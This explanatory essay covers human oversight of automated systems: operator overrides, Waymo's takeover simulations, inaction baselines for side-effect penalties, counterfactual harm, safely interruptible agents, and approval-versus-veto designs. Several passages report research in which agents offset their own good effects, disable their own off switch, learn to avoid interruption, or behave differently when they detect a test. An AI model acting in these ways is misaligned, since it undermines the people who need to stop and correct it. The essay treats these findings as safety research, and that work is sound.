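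Reading the design helps even less with an AI agent, because nobody has written down all the steps it might take. Standard supervisory control has the same limitation because it needs a model of the plant. *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) belongs to a line of research that uses data instead.

A company can also run the system without operators and see what happens. This is easy with test invoices, but it can be dangerous with a machine that needs an operator for safety. The company could use its ordinary records instead, but wherever an operator overrode the system, those records don't show what would have happened otherwise.

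Suppose the clerk in version B stops 40 of 1,000 invoices in a month, and the log shows that 2 of the 960 the company paid were forged. Without her, the company would have paid 2 forged invoices if all 40 stopped invoices were genuine, and 42 if all 40 were forged. From the log alone, the default rate could be anywhere between 0.2 and 4.2 per cent. To narrow this range, someone has to find out how many of the 40 were forged.

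Comparing the invoices the clerk watched with those she didn't can give the wrong result. Heitmann reproduces medical figures that show why. Among all patients, 83 per cent of those who took a drug recovered, against 78 per cent of those who didn't. But patients who didn't take the drug did better both among those with low blood pressure, by 93 per cent to 87, and among those with high blood pressure, by 73 per cent to 69. The drug takers did better overall because far more of them had low blood pressure, and those patients tended to recover with or without the drug. Whether we should compare within the groups depends on whether blood pressure influenced who took the drug or the drug changed the blood pressure.

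Similarly, if the clerk mostly watches invoices from suppliers with a bad history, the invoices she doesn't watch will look safe, and the company may conclude it doesn't need her. A supplier's history comes before her decision to watch, so the company should compare watched and unwatched invoices from suppliers with similar histories.

### Waymo's simulated collisions

The remaining method is to simulate what would have followed each override. The self-driving car company Waymo published a detailed example in 2020, when its test cars mostly had trained operators who could take over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo wanted to know whether the car would otherwise have hit something.

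The company first gave its driving software the recorded sensor data and the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, then simulated the next few seconds. It used the software version that had been running in the car at the time, because newer versions had benefited from lessons from the same takeovers and could have made the results misleading.

Waymo then checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded position of anyone else on the road. An overlap didn't prove that there would have been a collision, because other people might have reacted differently to the simulated car. In an example from the paper, the software slows down for a pedestrian near a crossing, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and resumes the original speed, so the car behind never brakes. If the simulation combined the slower Waymo car with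 the recorded path of the car behind, it could show a collision that an ordinary driver would have avoided. In such cases Waymo replaced the recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve.

More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers led to no simulated contact. This figure counts every end of automated driving, and only a tiny fraction of takeovers had to do with safety, so it does not show that the operators were too cautious. The study reported 47 contacts, of which 18 were real and 29 simulated. Waymo included two more real collisions among the 29 because they happened after a takeover and the simulation suggested that they would have been somewhat worse without it. Of the eight most severe events, in which an airbag opened or would have opened, five were simulated. The accident log alone would have left out more than half of the contacts on the cars' default paths.

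The results depend on assumptions about how other people would act. In one event, a car came towards the Waymo vehicle in the wrong lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo vehicle stops and the other car hits it at 29 miles per hour. This assumes that the other driver, whom Waymo judged to be badly impaired or tired, would have done nothing to avoid the crash. Waymo's models also gave a single reaction to each situation, although real drivers vary, so each takeover has one plausible default path rather than a distribution of paths. Schwall and colleagues mention that modelling a range of reactions is possible but more complex. They call simulations like theirs informative but not definitive.

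Waymo had little real driving to check the simulations against. Its cars drove 65,000 miles with no operator and had one collision, in which another car hit a Waymo car from behind. The supervised cars' rate, including simulated contacts, implies about half a contact over that distance, but one collision is too few to show whether the estimate was right. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor real driving is enough alone to decide whether a car is ready to drive without an operator. Waymo also used closed-course tests to check the assumptions behind its simulations.

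*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed AI agent systems in 26 fields. Of these, 74 per cent relied primarily on human evaluation, and 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before an intervention. The records of most of these systems are therefore unlikely to show what they would do in the next ten steps without a person.

A company could adapt Waymo's method to a payment agent. Each time the clerk objects, the company could save the agent's state, restore it in a copy with no access to the bank, and run the copy 100 times from that point. This would show how often the agent would have paid, not just whether it could have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that reviewing an agent's overall performance requires a record of its actions, not only of its predictions. To restart the agent from the moment of an objection,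 the company would also need a record of everything the agent had read by then. If the rest of the task depended on emails from the supplier, someone would have to simulate the supplier too.

### When the default changes

Overrides can make an estimate of the default out of date. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that developers can use people's interactions with a system to train it further. If the payment agent is trained on the clerk's objections, it may start rejecting the invoices she used to stop, or it may learn to avoid being interrupted. Either way, simulations run before that training may no longer predict what the agent does. A claim about the default path should therefore include a date and the version of the system.

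A system may also behave differently in a test than in normal use. If all the test invoices come from an invented supplier and no money moves, an agent may detect this and handle them more or less carefully than real ones. Using copies of past invoices makes the test harder to distinguish from real work. The company can also compare the test results with those for similar real invoices that the clerk left alone. If the agent completes 97 per cent of payments in the test but only 90 per cent for those real invoices, the test has not measured the default.

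## Doing nothing as the baseline for an AI system's effects

In the invoice process, the software runs and a person may intervene. We can also treat an AI system as the agent that intervenes in the world. The default is then what would happen without the system, and the system's effect is the difference between that and what actually happens. AI researchers call this default an inaction baseline. They have used it to discourage systems from causing damage while pursuing a goal, and related ideas appear in definitions of harm and in work on machines that people can safely interrupt.

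### Before, after and without the agent

In *Act and Ability*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright described acting as interfering with "the course of nature". A person can open a door only if it is closed and not about to open "of itself". If a spring pulls the door open whenever it closes, people can close it or hold it shut, but nobody can open it.

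To describe an act we need three states: the one before it, the one after it, and the one that would have followed had the agent not interfered. In von Wright's 1963 work, the third state appears as a condition for acting. In *Von Wright's Action Revisited*, Lucas (2006) finds all three together in a later work of von Wright's and builds a logic on them. Von Wright never named the third state, so Segerberg calls it the "null-point" in *Getting Started*, a history of the logic of action.

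If each state can be "open" or "closed", there are eight combinations:

| Door before | Door without her | If it ends up open | If it ends up closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | She opened it | She left it closed |
| Closed | Open | She let it open | She kept it closed |
| Open | Open | She left it open | She closed it |
| Open | Closed | She kept it open | She let it close |

The states before and after are not enough to tell whether an agent acted. If a server was running at nine and is still running at ten, a maintenance program may have done nothing or may have prevented a crash. The null-point, which is what would happen without the agent's intervention, also limits what the agent can do on a given occasion. As the chapter *The Logic of Action* explains, an agent can destroy but not preserve a state that would otherwise last, and can preserve but not destroy one that would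 otherwise end.

Half the entries in the table are cases of letting things be, which von Wright calls forbearing. An agent forbears to do something only if she can do it and doesn't. In version B, the software pays after 30 minutes unless the clerk objects, so she forbears to stop a payment when she lets it through. In version C, the software pays at once, so she can't stop the payment and therefore can't forbear to stop it.

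The third state is harder to define when other people can also act. Von Wright uses "of itself" to mean through natural causes, independently of any agent. Segerberg's model for several agents accordingly defines the null-point as what happens if *everybody* does nothing. Suppose the software pays an invoice at noon, and a clerk would otherwise have paid it at one o'clock. If everybody had done nothing, the invoice would be unpaid at the end of the day, so the software has made a difference. If we remove only the software, the clerk pays the invoice, so the software has made no difference by the end of the day. AI researchers usually want to know what one system adds while people carry on with their lives, so they remove only the system.

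### Three baselines for a penalty

Reinforcement learning is a method of training in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the designers attach to what they want. If they reward a robot for carrying a box across a room and forget to mention the vase in its way, the robot may walk through the vase. Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone, so Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a general penalty on changing the world. At each step the agent receives

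r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t. The state s′ is the baseline, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty for deviating. With a suitable β, the robot goes round the vase, because the detour reduces its reward only slightly. A robot that has to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, because it can't get the reward otherwise.

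Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

- Starting state: the world as it was when the agent began.
- Inaction: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
- Stepwise inaction: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action.

The starting state works well as a baseline if only the agent changes things. To show what happens otherwise, Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to walk to a goal, and it can get there just as fast without touching the dish. But once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent is penalised. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. An invoice-checking agent with the same baseline would have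 a reason to block payments that its human colleagues make.

The inaction baseline removes the agent's incentive to take the dish. The customer would have eaten the sushi without the agent, so the meal is part of the baseline and the agent is not penalized for it. This works only because the baseline assumes that the customer still acts when the agent does nothing. Under Segerberg's null-point, where everybody does nothing, the customer would not eat, and the agent would again have a reason to take the dish.

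### Saving a vase and putting it back

The inaction baseline causes problems when the agent's task is to prevent something. In another of the simulated worlds, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. We want the agent to take the vase off and then stay put.

Without the agent, however, the vase would have broken, so the baseline soon contains a broken vase. From then on, the agent loses points for every step the vase is intact. Suppose it loses 2 points per step, and 15 steps remain when the vase would have broken. An agent that keeps the vase safe ends with 50 − 15 × 2 = 20 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt, so that the vase breaks one step late, it ends with 50 − 2 = 48.

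A smaller β doesn't help. At 1 point per step, the totals are 35 and 49, so putting the vase back is still better. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour "offsetting", because the agent cancels its own effect after collecting the reward. Similarly, an agent rewarded for stopping a duplicate payment could gain by stopping it, collecting the reward and then sending the money anyway.

Under the stepwise baseline, each action is compared with doing nothing at that step. When the agent lifts the vase, it receives any penalty once, together with the reward. At the next step, the baseline already includes the vase beside the belt, so leaving it there brings no penalty.

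| Baseline | Sushi on its way to the customer | Vase after the rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent may take it off the belt | Agent leaves it in safety |
| Inaction | Agent leaves it alone | Agent may put it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Agent leaves it alone | Agent leaves it in safety |

But stepwise inaction also removes the incentive to undo changes that should be undone. Suppose a payment agent has to open a temporary connection to the bank. One step later, the open connection is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. Under the plain inaction baseline, the agent would have a reason to close the connection, because it would never have existed if the agent had done nothing. The calculation is the same for closing the connection as for breaking the vase, and only someone who knows the purpose of the task can tell which one undermines it.

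### What the gridworld tests found

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. They combined each baseline with three ways of measuring deviation. Unreachability asks how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty for anything irreversible, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability is finer:

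d = (1/|S|) × the sum over all states s of max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can certainly get from x to y and 0 if it can't, and |S| is the number of states. In a world of 100 states, if all are reachable from the baseline but only 90 from the current state, d is 0.1. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's attainable utility instead measures how much reward the agent could still collect under a range of other goals.

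Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. Its score, averaged over 20 repetitions, could range from 0 for the undesirable behaviour to 1 for the desired one. In the restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility, the score fell to 0 because the agent took the sushi. With either inaction baseline, the score was close to 1. Unreachability did no damage even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent could never return to the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and could not influence any choice.

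With the vase, an agent without a penalty scored 0.98. Several versions of the penalty with the inaction baseline lowered this to 0. In both worlds, a penalty meant to prevent damage led the agent to do damage that it mostly would not have done without the penalty. All the penalties with the stepwise baseline performed well here.

One version of relative reachability avoided offsetting even with plain inaction as the baseline. Its penalty depends only on whether the agent can still reach a state, however long that takes. An agent with an intact vase can always break it later, so it has lost no options and receives no penalty. A version that discounts distant states penalizes rescuing the vase, because the broken vase is now a few steps away. The choice of baseline therefore can't be judged entirely separately from the choice of measure.

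In a further test, the agent could disable its own off switch, which would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. No agent with the starting-state baseline did so, probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losing options disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any difference did not. This is probably because an agent that does nothing gets switched off, so staying on only adds options and a penalty for losses does not apply. However, penalising every difference also discourages improvements that people want.

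These 2018 experiments show that the incentives exist in worlds simple enough to isolate them, but not that the remedy works elsewhere. The agents used a perfect simulator to find out what would have happened without them, which a robot in a real kitchen does not have. Exact relative reachability also compares every state with every other, which means about a trillion pairs in a world with a million states. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the exact measure is impractical beyond gridworlds and suggest using a sample of representative states.

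### Effects that come later

A stepwise comparison made immediately after each action misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. Just after the action, the vase is intact in both the real world and the baseline. By the time it breaks, the baseline also starts with the vase on the belt, so the vase breaks there too and the agent receives no penalty.

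The remedy is to look ahead. Krakovna and colleagues imagine the agent doing nothing from now on, once starting from the actual state and once from the baseline state, and compare the two futures. They call these imagined futures "inaction rollouts". If V₀, V₁, V₂ and so on are the values of the successive states in a rollout, its total value is

(1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …),

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later states less weight. Let V be 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it is broken, and let γ be 0.9. If the vase never goes on the belt, the total is 1. If it goes on the belt and breaks after two steps, the total is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The agent is charged for the difference of 0.81 at the moment it puts the vase down.

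The weighting reduces the penalty for slow damage. If the belt is so long that the vase takes 20 steps to break, the penalty is only 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Turner and his colleagues compared the two futures at a single later moment, which is simpler but misses anything that happens afterward.

Rollouts also penalize the agent as if it would never act again. If the agent puts the vase on the belt, planning to pick it up at the other end, it receives a penalty for a breakage that won't happen.

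### Doing nothing in a moving car

All these baselines require a definition of doing nothing, which is easy to give for a robot standing in an empty room. Krakovna and colleagues give the robot an action with the same effect as being switched off for one step. They also mention Armstrong and Levinstein's definition, in which inaction means that nobody ever turned the system on. The two definitions can differ even for a machine that never moves. For example, a robot standing idle in a corridor is in people's way, which it wouldn't be if the supplier had never delivered it.

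The difficulty is greater for a system already in motion. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The stepwise baseline compares the agent's actions with that crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, or for nearly anything else short of a crash.

Going back to the baseline of inaction from the start doesn't solve this. If the agent had never driven, the car would still be in the garage with clean seats. The spilled coffee now counts as an effect, but so does the whole journey, including the passenger's arrival.

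Even "doing nothing for one second" needs a rule that defines what the car does. The car could keep its last steering angle and speed, or let go of the wheel and the accelerator, just as the cart that lost its remote controller could hold its last command or treat silence as zero. On a bend, either rule may put the car in the ditch. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better baseline, but note that such a baseline is hard to define without referring to the task. Following the road is also something a driver does, so the baseline becomes competent driving, and the agent's effect becomes the difference between its driving and a competent driver's.

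If an agent stops halfway through a batch of 300 salary transfers, half the staff go unpaid. An engineer measuring the effect of the agent's next action has to decide whether to compare the result with the unfinished batch or with the batch as the payroll office would have completed it.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

The same choice arises in defining harm. On a widely accepted account, an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula that an algorithm can use. Their opening example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent.

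Out of 100 patients, 80 survive under either treatment. With treatment 1, 60 are cured, and half of the other 40 recover without help. With treatment 2, 80 are cured. An algorithm that uses only survival rates ranks the treatments equally, although doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

The two treatments differ in which patients die. Of the 100 patients, 50 would have recovered untreated. Treatment 1 kills none of these, while treatment 2 kills 10 of them (20 per cent). Treatment 2 offsets these deaths by saving 40 of the 50 patients who would have died untreated, compared with 30 for treatment 1.

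To measure harm, Richens and colleagues choose a default action and work out what would probably have happened under it, given what did happen. The harm is the expected value of

max{0, U(default) − U(actual)},

where U is how well off the person is. The "max" counts only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default, so one patient's gain can't cancel another's loss. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefits, calculated the same way in the other direction, are 0.3 and 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 in both cases, which is the gain in the survival rate from 50 to 80 per cent.

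An algorithm can then give harm extra weight by maximising U − λ × harm. The two treatments score equally when λ = 0, but when λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

These verdicts assume that the default is inaction, but Richens and colleagues allow other defaults. They suggest a placebo for judging a medicine and standard clinical practice for judging a negligent decision. The table shows how many patients out of 100 each choice harms under three defaults, assuming that the treatments' effects are independent of each other and of whether the patient would have recovered untreated.

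| Choice | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 10 | 16 | 0 |

Treatment 1 harms nobody if the default is no treatment, but it harms 16 patients if the default is treatment 2, which would have saved them. The zeros on the diagonal are there by definition, because nothing can be worse than itself. Choosing a default therefore exempts one course of action from ever counting as harmful. If the default is no treatment, an algorithm with a large λ can always avoid blame for harm by leaving patients untreated, but doing so harms 30 patients if the default is treatment 1.

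Richens and colleagues need a causal model to calculate these figures, because no trial can show how the same patient would have done under the other treatment. If the effects of the two treatments are not independent, the 16 in the table could be anything from 10 to 20, even if every survival rate stayed the same.

The choice of default matters just as much for an AI assistant that handles money. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20. If the default is to leave the investment alone, multiplying by 20 harms Alice in the 16 per cent of cases in which the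 return is below zero, while the trade can't harm her. Cancelling harms her in the 58 per cent of cases in which she would have received more than $80, even though it looks like the cautious option. But if the default is to cancel, the same trade harms her in the roughly 38 per cent of cases in which she ends up with less than $80.

### The waiter's missing tip

A definition of harm based on what would otherwise have happened can count a failure to help as harm. If Batman leaves a restaurant without tipping, the waiter is worse off than if Batman had tipped. The simple counterfactual account therefore implies that Batman harmed the waiter, and that so did anyone else who could have given him money and didn't.

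Beckers, Chockler and Halpern try to avoid this in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) by adding a default *utility*, a level of well-being to compare the outcome with. An act harms someone only if it meets certain conditions on causation and leaves the person below that level. If the default is to receive no tip, the waiter is not below it and Batman has not harmed him. If the default is to receive a tip, as it might be where waiters depend on tips for their income, Batman has harmed him.

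*A Causal Analysis of Harm* describes two scenarios with the same causal structure. Even if their utilities are also the same, the definition of harm can lead to different verdicts because the defaults differ, as they did for the assassination and the tornado.

In the formula by Richens and colleagues, the default is an action whose result varies from case to case, whereas a default utility can stay fixed. Suppose a payment agent owes a supplier €1,000 and sends €900. The supplier is €900 better off than if the agent had done nothing, so by that baseline he has suffered no harm, but he is €100 worse off than if the agent had taken the standard action of paying in full. A default utility is based on what the supplier should have had, rather than on what the agent would otherwise have done. If that is €1,000, he is below the default, and we still have to determine whether the agent's act caused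 the shortfall.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* accepts that many factors can go into a good default and that the scenarios don't specify one. For euthanasia, it expects reasonable people to disagree about the default and so about whether there was harm. Someone may find no harm if they compare a patient's death with the painful weeks she had left, but will find harm if they compare it with a healthy life. A critic could object, as Blanchard and Schaffer did about causation, that such a theory has a free parameter. But the parameter at least helps show where people disagree, since two people who argue about whether the patient was harmed may agree on every fact and on the definition of harm, and differ only on the comparison.

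An AI system's designers have to choose a baseline in advance, because the system can't calculate harm without one. They could use what usually happens, what people are entitled to, or what would happen if the system did nothing, and each choice makes different actions look harmless.

### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

A person may also interrupt an AI system while it is still learning, and its designers then need to keep the interruptions from changing what it does by default. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside, which its designers care about more, for a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and then a human has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes now earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot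 learns to stay inside, which nobody intended. A more capable system might learn to disable the button that stops it.

Orseau and Armstrong attribute the problem to the robot treating the human's interventions as part of its task, when they should be external to it. They want the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Their first step is to change what an interruption is. Pressing the button doesn't alter the robot's surroundings or its reward. It temporarily replaces the robot's own way of choosing actions, its policy, with another one, such as "stop" or "step back from the cliff". If I is 1 when the conditions for an interruption hold and 0 when they don't, the probability that the robot takes a given action is

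θI × (its probability under the imposed policy) + (1 − θI) × (its probability under the robot's own policy).

θ is the probability that the button works when somebody presses it. It has to start below 1, because a robot that people always stop at the same place can never explore beyond it, and then it rises towards 1. One schedule that meets the conditions of the proof sets θ to 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the button still fails about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but gives the robot less chance to explore. An operator who needs to stop a robot in an emergency is unlikely to accept a button that sometimes fails, so this part of the method suits a simulator better than a real warehouse.

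Whether a robot learns from interruptions then depends on its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard rules that keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, both move the estimate towards a target. The targets are

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next state)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action actually taken in the next state).

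γ is again the discount factor. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the robot will act as well as it can from the next step on, even if it then does something else. Sarsa instead bases the estimate on what the robot actually does, including anything the operator forces on it.

An example from a proof by Orseau and Armstrong shows how this changes behaviour. It can be pictured as a robot in a two-room world, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. If the robot stays in room 1, it earns 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8. If it goes to room 2, it earns 1 for the move and 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 2. In room 2, however, the operator may force it to take an action that earns nothing.

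Suppose the robot goes to room 2 and the operator interrupts it there. The robot's estimates there are 2 for its best action and 1 for the forced one. The Q-learning target for going there is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as without the interruption. The Sarsa target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If the operator interrupts half the time, the Sarsa targets average 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 for staying in room 1. The Sarsa robot therefore learns to stay in room 1, where nobody can interrupt it, while the Q-learning robot keeps going to room 2.

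Sarsa needs only a small change. When the operator has forced an action, the robot instead computes the target with an action drawn from its own policy. Orseau and Armstrong call this version Safe Sarsa and prove that, like Q-learning, it eventually chooses as well as it would have without interruptions.

The proofs assume that an interruption works by imposing actions on the robot. If a human carries the robot indoors, the robot may treat this as a consequence of going outside. Q-learning then gives no protection, because the interruption has changed the rewards and the next states, and the robot will again prefer to sort boxes. The proofs also assume a finite world in which the robot can get from any state to any other, so it can't break anything permanently. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result in a much larger class of worlds, for an idealised agent that no computer could run. They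 leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without estimates like Q, can be repaired as easily as Sarsa.

It is sometimes wrong for a system to learn to act as if interruptions never happen. Suppose a company shuts its robot down from 2 to 3 a.m. every night. A robot that has learned to ignore this may be halfway up a ramp with a heavy box at 1:59. It should put the box down and then accept the shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong think this may require a completely different solution.

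## What a system does when nobody answers

A company that lets someone approve or stop an automated action also has to decide what the system does if that person never answers. She may be ill or asleep, or the message may not have reached her. The designer has to decide who may act, how long they have, what the system does if they don't answer, and whether anyone can undo the result. In version B of the invoice software, the clerk has 30 minutes to object. If the clerk doesn't object, the software pays the invoice, and the company can recover a wrong payment only if the supplier cooperates.

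These choices depend on one another. A longer time limit helps the clerk in version B, because she can check more invoices before the software pays them. If silence led to cancellation instead, a longer limit would mainly help the suppliers, because the clerk would have more time to respond to their invoices. A company that can reverse a mistake the same day can accept a shorter limit than one that can't.

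### Levels 5 and 6 of the automation scale

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for deciding which of a system's functions to automate, and how far. It uses a ten-level scale, which *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) traces to earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank.

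At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, a few of them, or just one. At level 5 it acts if the human approves, as in version A of the invoice software, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts, as in version B. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first, and the levels differ only in when it informs the human. Version C is at level 7 if the software sends the clerk its log, and at level 8 if she has to ask for it.

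Baum and Laux claim that the step from level 5 to level 6 changes the kind of role the human has, from in the loop to on the loop, even though it looks no bigger than the other steps.

One could object that the difference is only one of degree, because the designer can make the veto period any length. If the clerk had ten years to object, the software would hold an invoice almost as firmly as in version A. Baum and Laux could rightly reply that the payment still eventually goes out without her, but that doesn't help a supplier who needs the money this month. Whether she is in the loop or on the loop depends on whether the description of the process includes a date. If she can also release payments early, she is on the loop for "pay the supplier at some point" but in the loop for "pay the supplier this month", because no payment leaves this month unless she releases it.

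### 10,000 payments under approval and veto

To see the effect of the choice, suppose the company has 10,000 payments to make and 100 of them are wrong. The clerk has time to check 60 per cent of the payments. She catches 80 per cent of the errors she sees and never stops a correct payment by mistake.

She therefore looks at 6,000 payments, of which 60 are wrong. She catches 48 of those and misses 12. The 4,000 payments she doesn't look at include 40 wrong ones and 3,960 correct ones. The outcome for every payment she looks at is the same under either rule, so the rules differ only in what happens to the other 4,000.

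| | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments that go out | 12 | 52 |
| Wrong payments the clerk stops | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong payments held because nobody looked | 40 | 0 |
| Correct payments that go out | 5,940 | 9,900 |
| Correct payments held because nobody looked | 3,960 | 0 |

Approval prevents 40 more wrong payments than veto but delays 3,960 correct ones. Approval is worthwhile if a wrong payment costs more than 3,960 ÷ 40 = 99 times as much as a delayed one. If a delay costs €5 in late fees and phone calls, a wrong payment would have to cost more than €495.

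The figure of 99 is the ratio of correct to wrong payments among the invoices the clerk doesn't check, so it would be the same if she checked only a tenth of the invoices or caught every error in those she checked. Choosing well which invoices to check would raise the ratio and strengthen the case for veto. If she picks out the suspicious ones, and her 6,000 include 90 of the 100 wrong ones, the other 4,000 contain only 10 errors and 3,990 correct payments. A wrong payment would then have to cost 399 times as much as a delay for approval to be worthwhile.

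Being able to undo a payment has a similar effect. If the company usually recovers three quarters of the money, a wrong payment costs it only a quarter of the amount. With delays at €5 and the original ratio of 99, the average wrong payment would have to exceed €1,980, ignoring the cost of getting the money back.

The two rules also have different effects when the clerk has less time. If she looks at only 30 per cent of the payments, approval lets out 6 wrong ones and holds 6,930 correct ones, while veto lets out 76 wrong ones. A shortage of staff therefore delays payments under approval, and suppliers soon ring to complain, but under veto it lets out wrong payments, which the company may not discover for months.

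All this assumes that the clerk works the same way under both rules, which is doubtful. With 4,000 invoices stuck in her queue and suppliers on the phone, she may start approving everything. If she looks at all 10,000 but catches only 20 per cent of the errors, 80 wrong payments go out. Under veto, a clerk who carefully checks 60 per cent of the payments stops 48 of the 100 errors, so 52 go out. Approval therefore does better only if she catches more than 48 per cent of the errors. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which applies Baum and Laux's distinction, describes routine approval as no oversight at all.

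### A loan refused because nobody replied

A system that requires a person's approval can still make a decision without one if the approval has a time limit. Suppose a bank's software assesses loan requests and passes each one to a loan officer, who must approve it before the bank grants the loan. If he doesn't answer within ten days, the software refuses the request and sends the applicant a letter.

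In one month a bank receives 1,000 loan requests. The loan officer approves 600, refuses 300 and doesn't get to the other 100, which the system refuses automatically. The bank therefore sends 400 refusals, a quarter of them without a human decision. If the officer would have approved the same share of the unanswered requests as of the others, about 67 people are refused a loan because he was busy.

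The bank can truthfully advertise that an officer approves every loan, but not that an officer decides every request, because the system can refuse a request without him. The same is true of the cancelled compensation requests. The refusal still affects the applicant, who may have to explain it to the next bank or give up a house he has agreed to buy.

The bank could drop the time limit and let unanswered requests wait. The software would then never refuse anyone by itself, but an applicant who needs the money by 1 March would lose the house anyway, and without a letter he might not know to try elsewhere. It would be better to pass the request to a second officer after five days, before any automatic refusal, and tell the applicant that nobody has looked at it yet.

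The bank's records should also distinguish the officer's refusals from automatic ones. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes a shared approval service for AI agents that labels each decision as made by a human or by an automated process. Without such a label, an auditor who sees 400 refusals next to the officer's name would assume the officer had read 400 requests.

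### Trains, cars and bombers

Long before anyone built an AI agent, designers of dangerous machines had to decide what a machine should do when its operator stopped responding. On a train, a vigilance device checks that the driver is still responsive. In the German version, the driver holds down a pedal or button and has to release it briefly at least every 30 seconds. If he doesn't, a lamp lights up, a tone sounds about two and a half seconds later, and the train brakes after another two and a half seconds. At 160 kilometres an hour, the train travels more than 1.5 kilometres between the driver's last release and the start of braking.

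The vigilance device requires the driver to release the pedal because an unconscious driver's weight could keep a simple pedal down. Every half minute, the driver in effect has to renew his permission for the train to run. But this only shows that he can work a pedal. A driver who does so out of habit may still have missed the last signal, just as a clerk can click "approve" without reading the invoice.

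Stopping suits a train because the signalling system keeps other trains away from it. A car that stops on a motorway has no such protection. SAE International, an engineering association, divides driving automation into levels unrelated to the ten-level scale. At SAE level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At SAE level 4, the car doesn't rely on anyone taking over, and if something goes wrong it brings itself to a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the side of the road.

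UN Regulation No. 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems, which are SAE level 3, to monitor whether the driver is in the seat and available. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request. In the basic version, it slows down in its lane with the hazard lights on and is meant to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds and another 160 while braking to a halt.

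The SAE levels show who has to be ready to act, but not what the car does if that person fails to. If the driver doesn't respond, a level 3 car under the UN rules stops by itself, much as a level 4 car might. A car stopped in a motorway lane is still a hazard, so "minimal risk" means only that stopping is less dangerous than the remaining alternatives.

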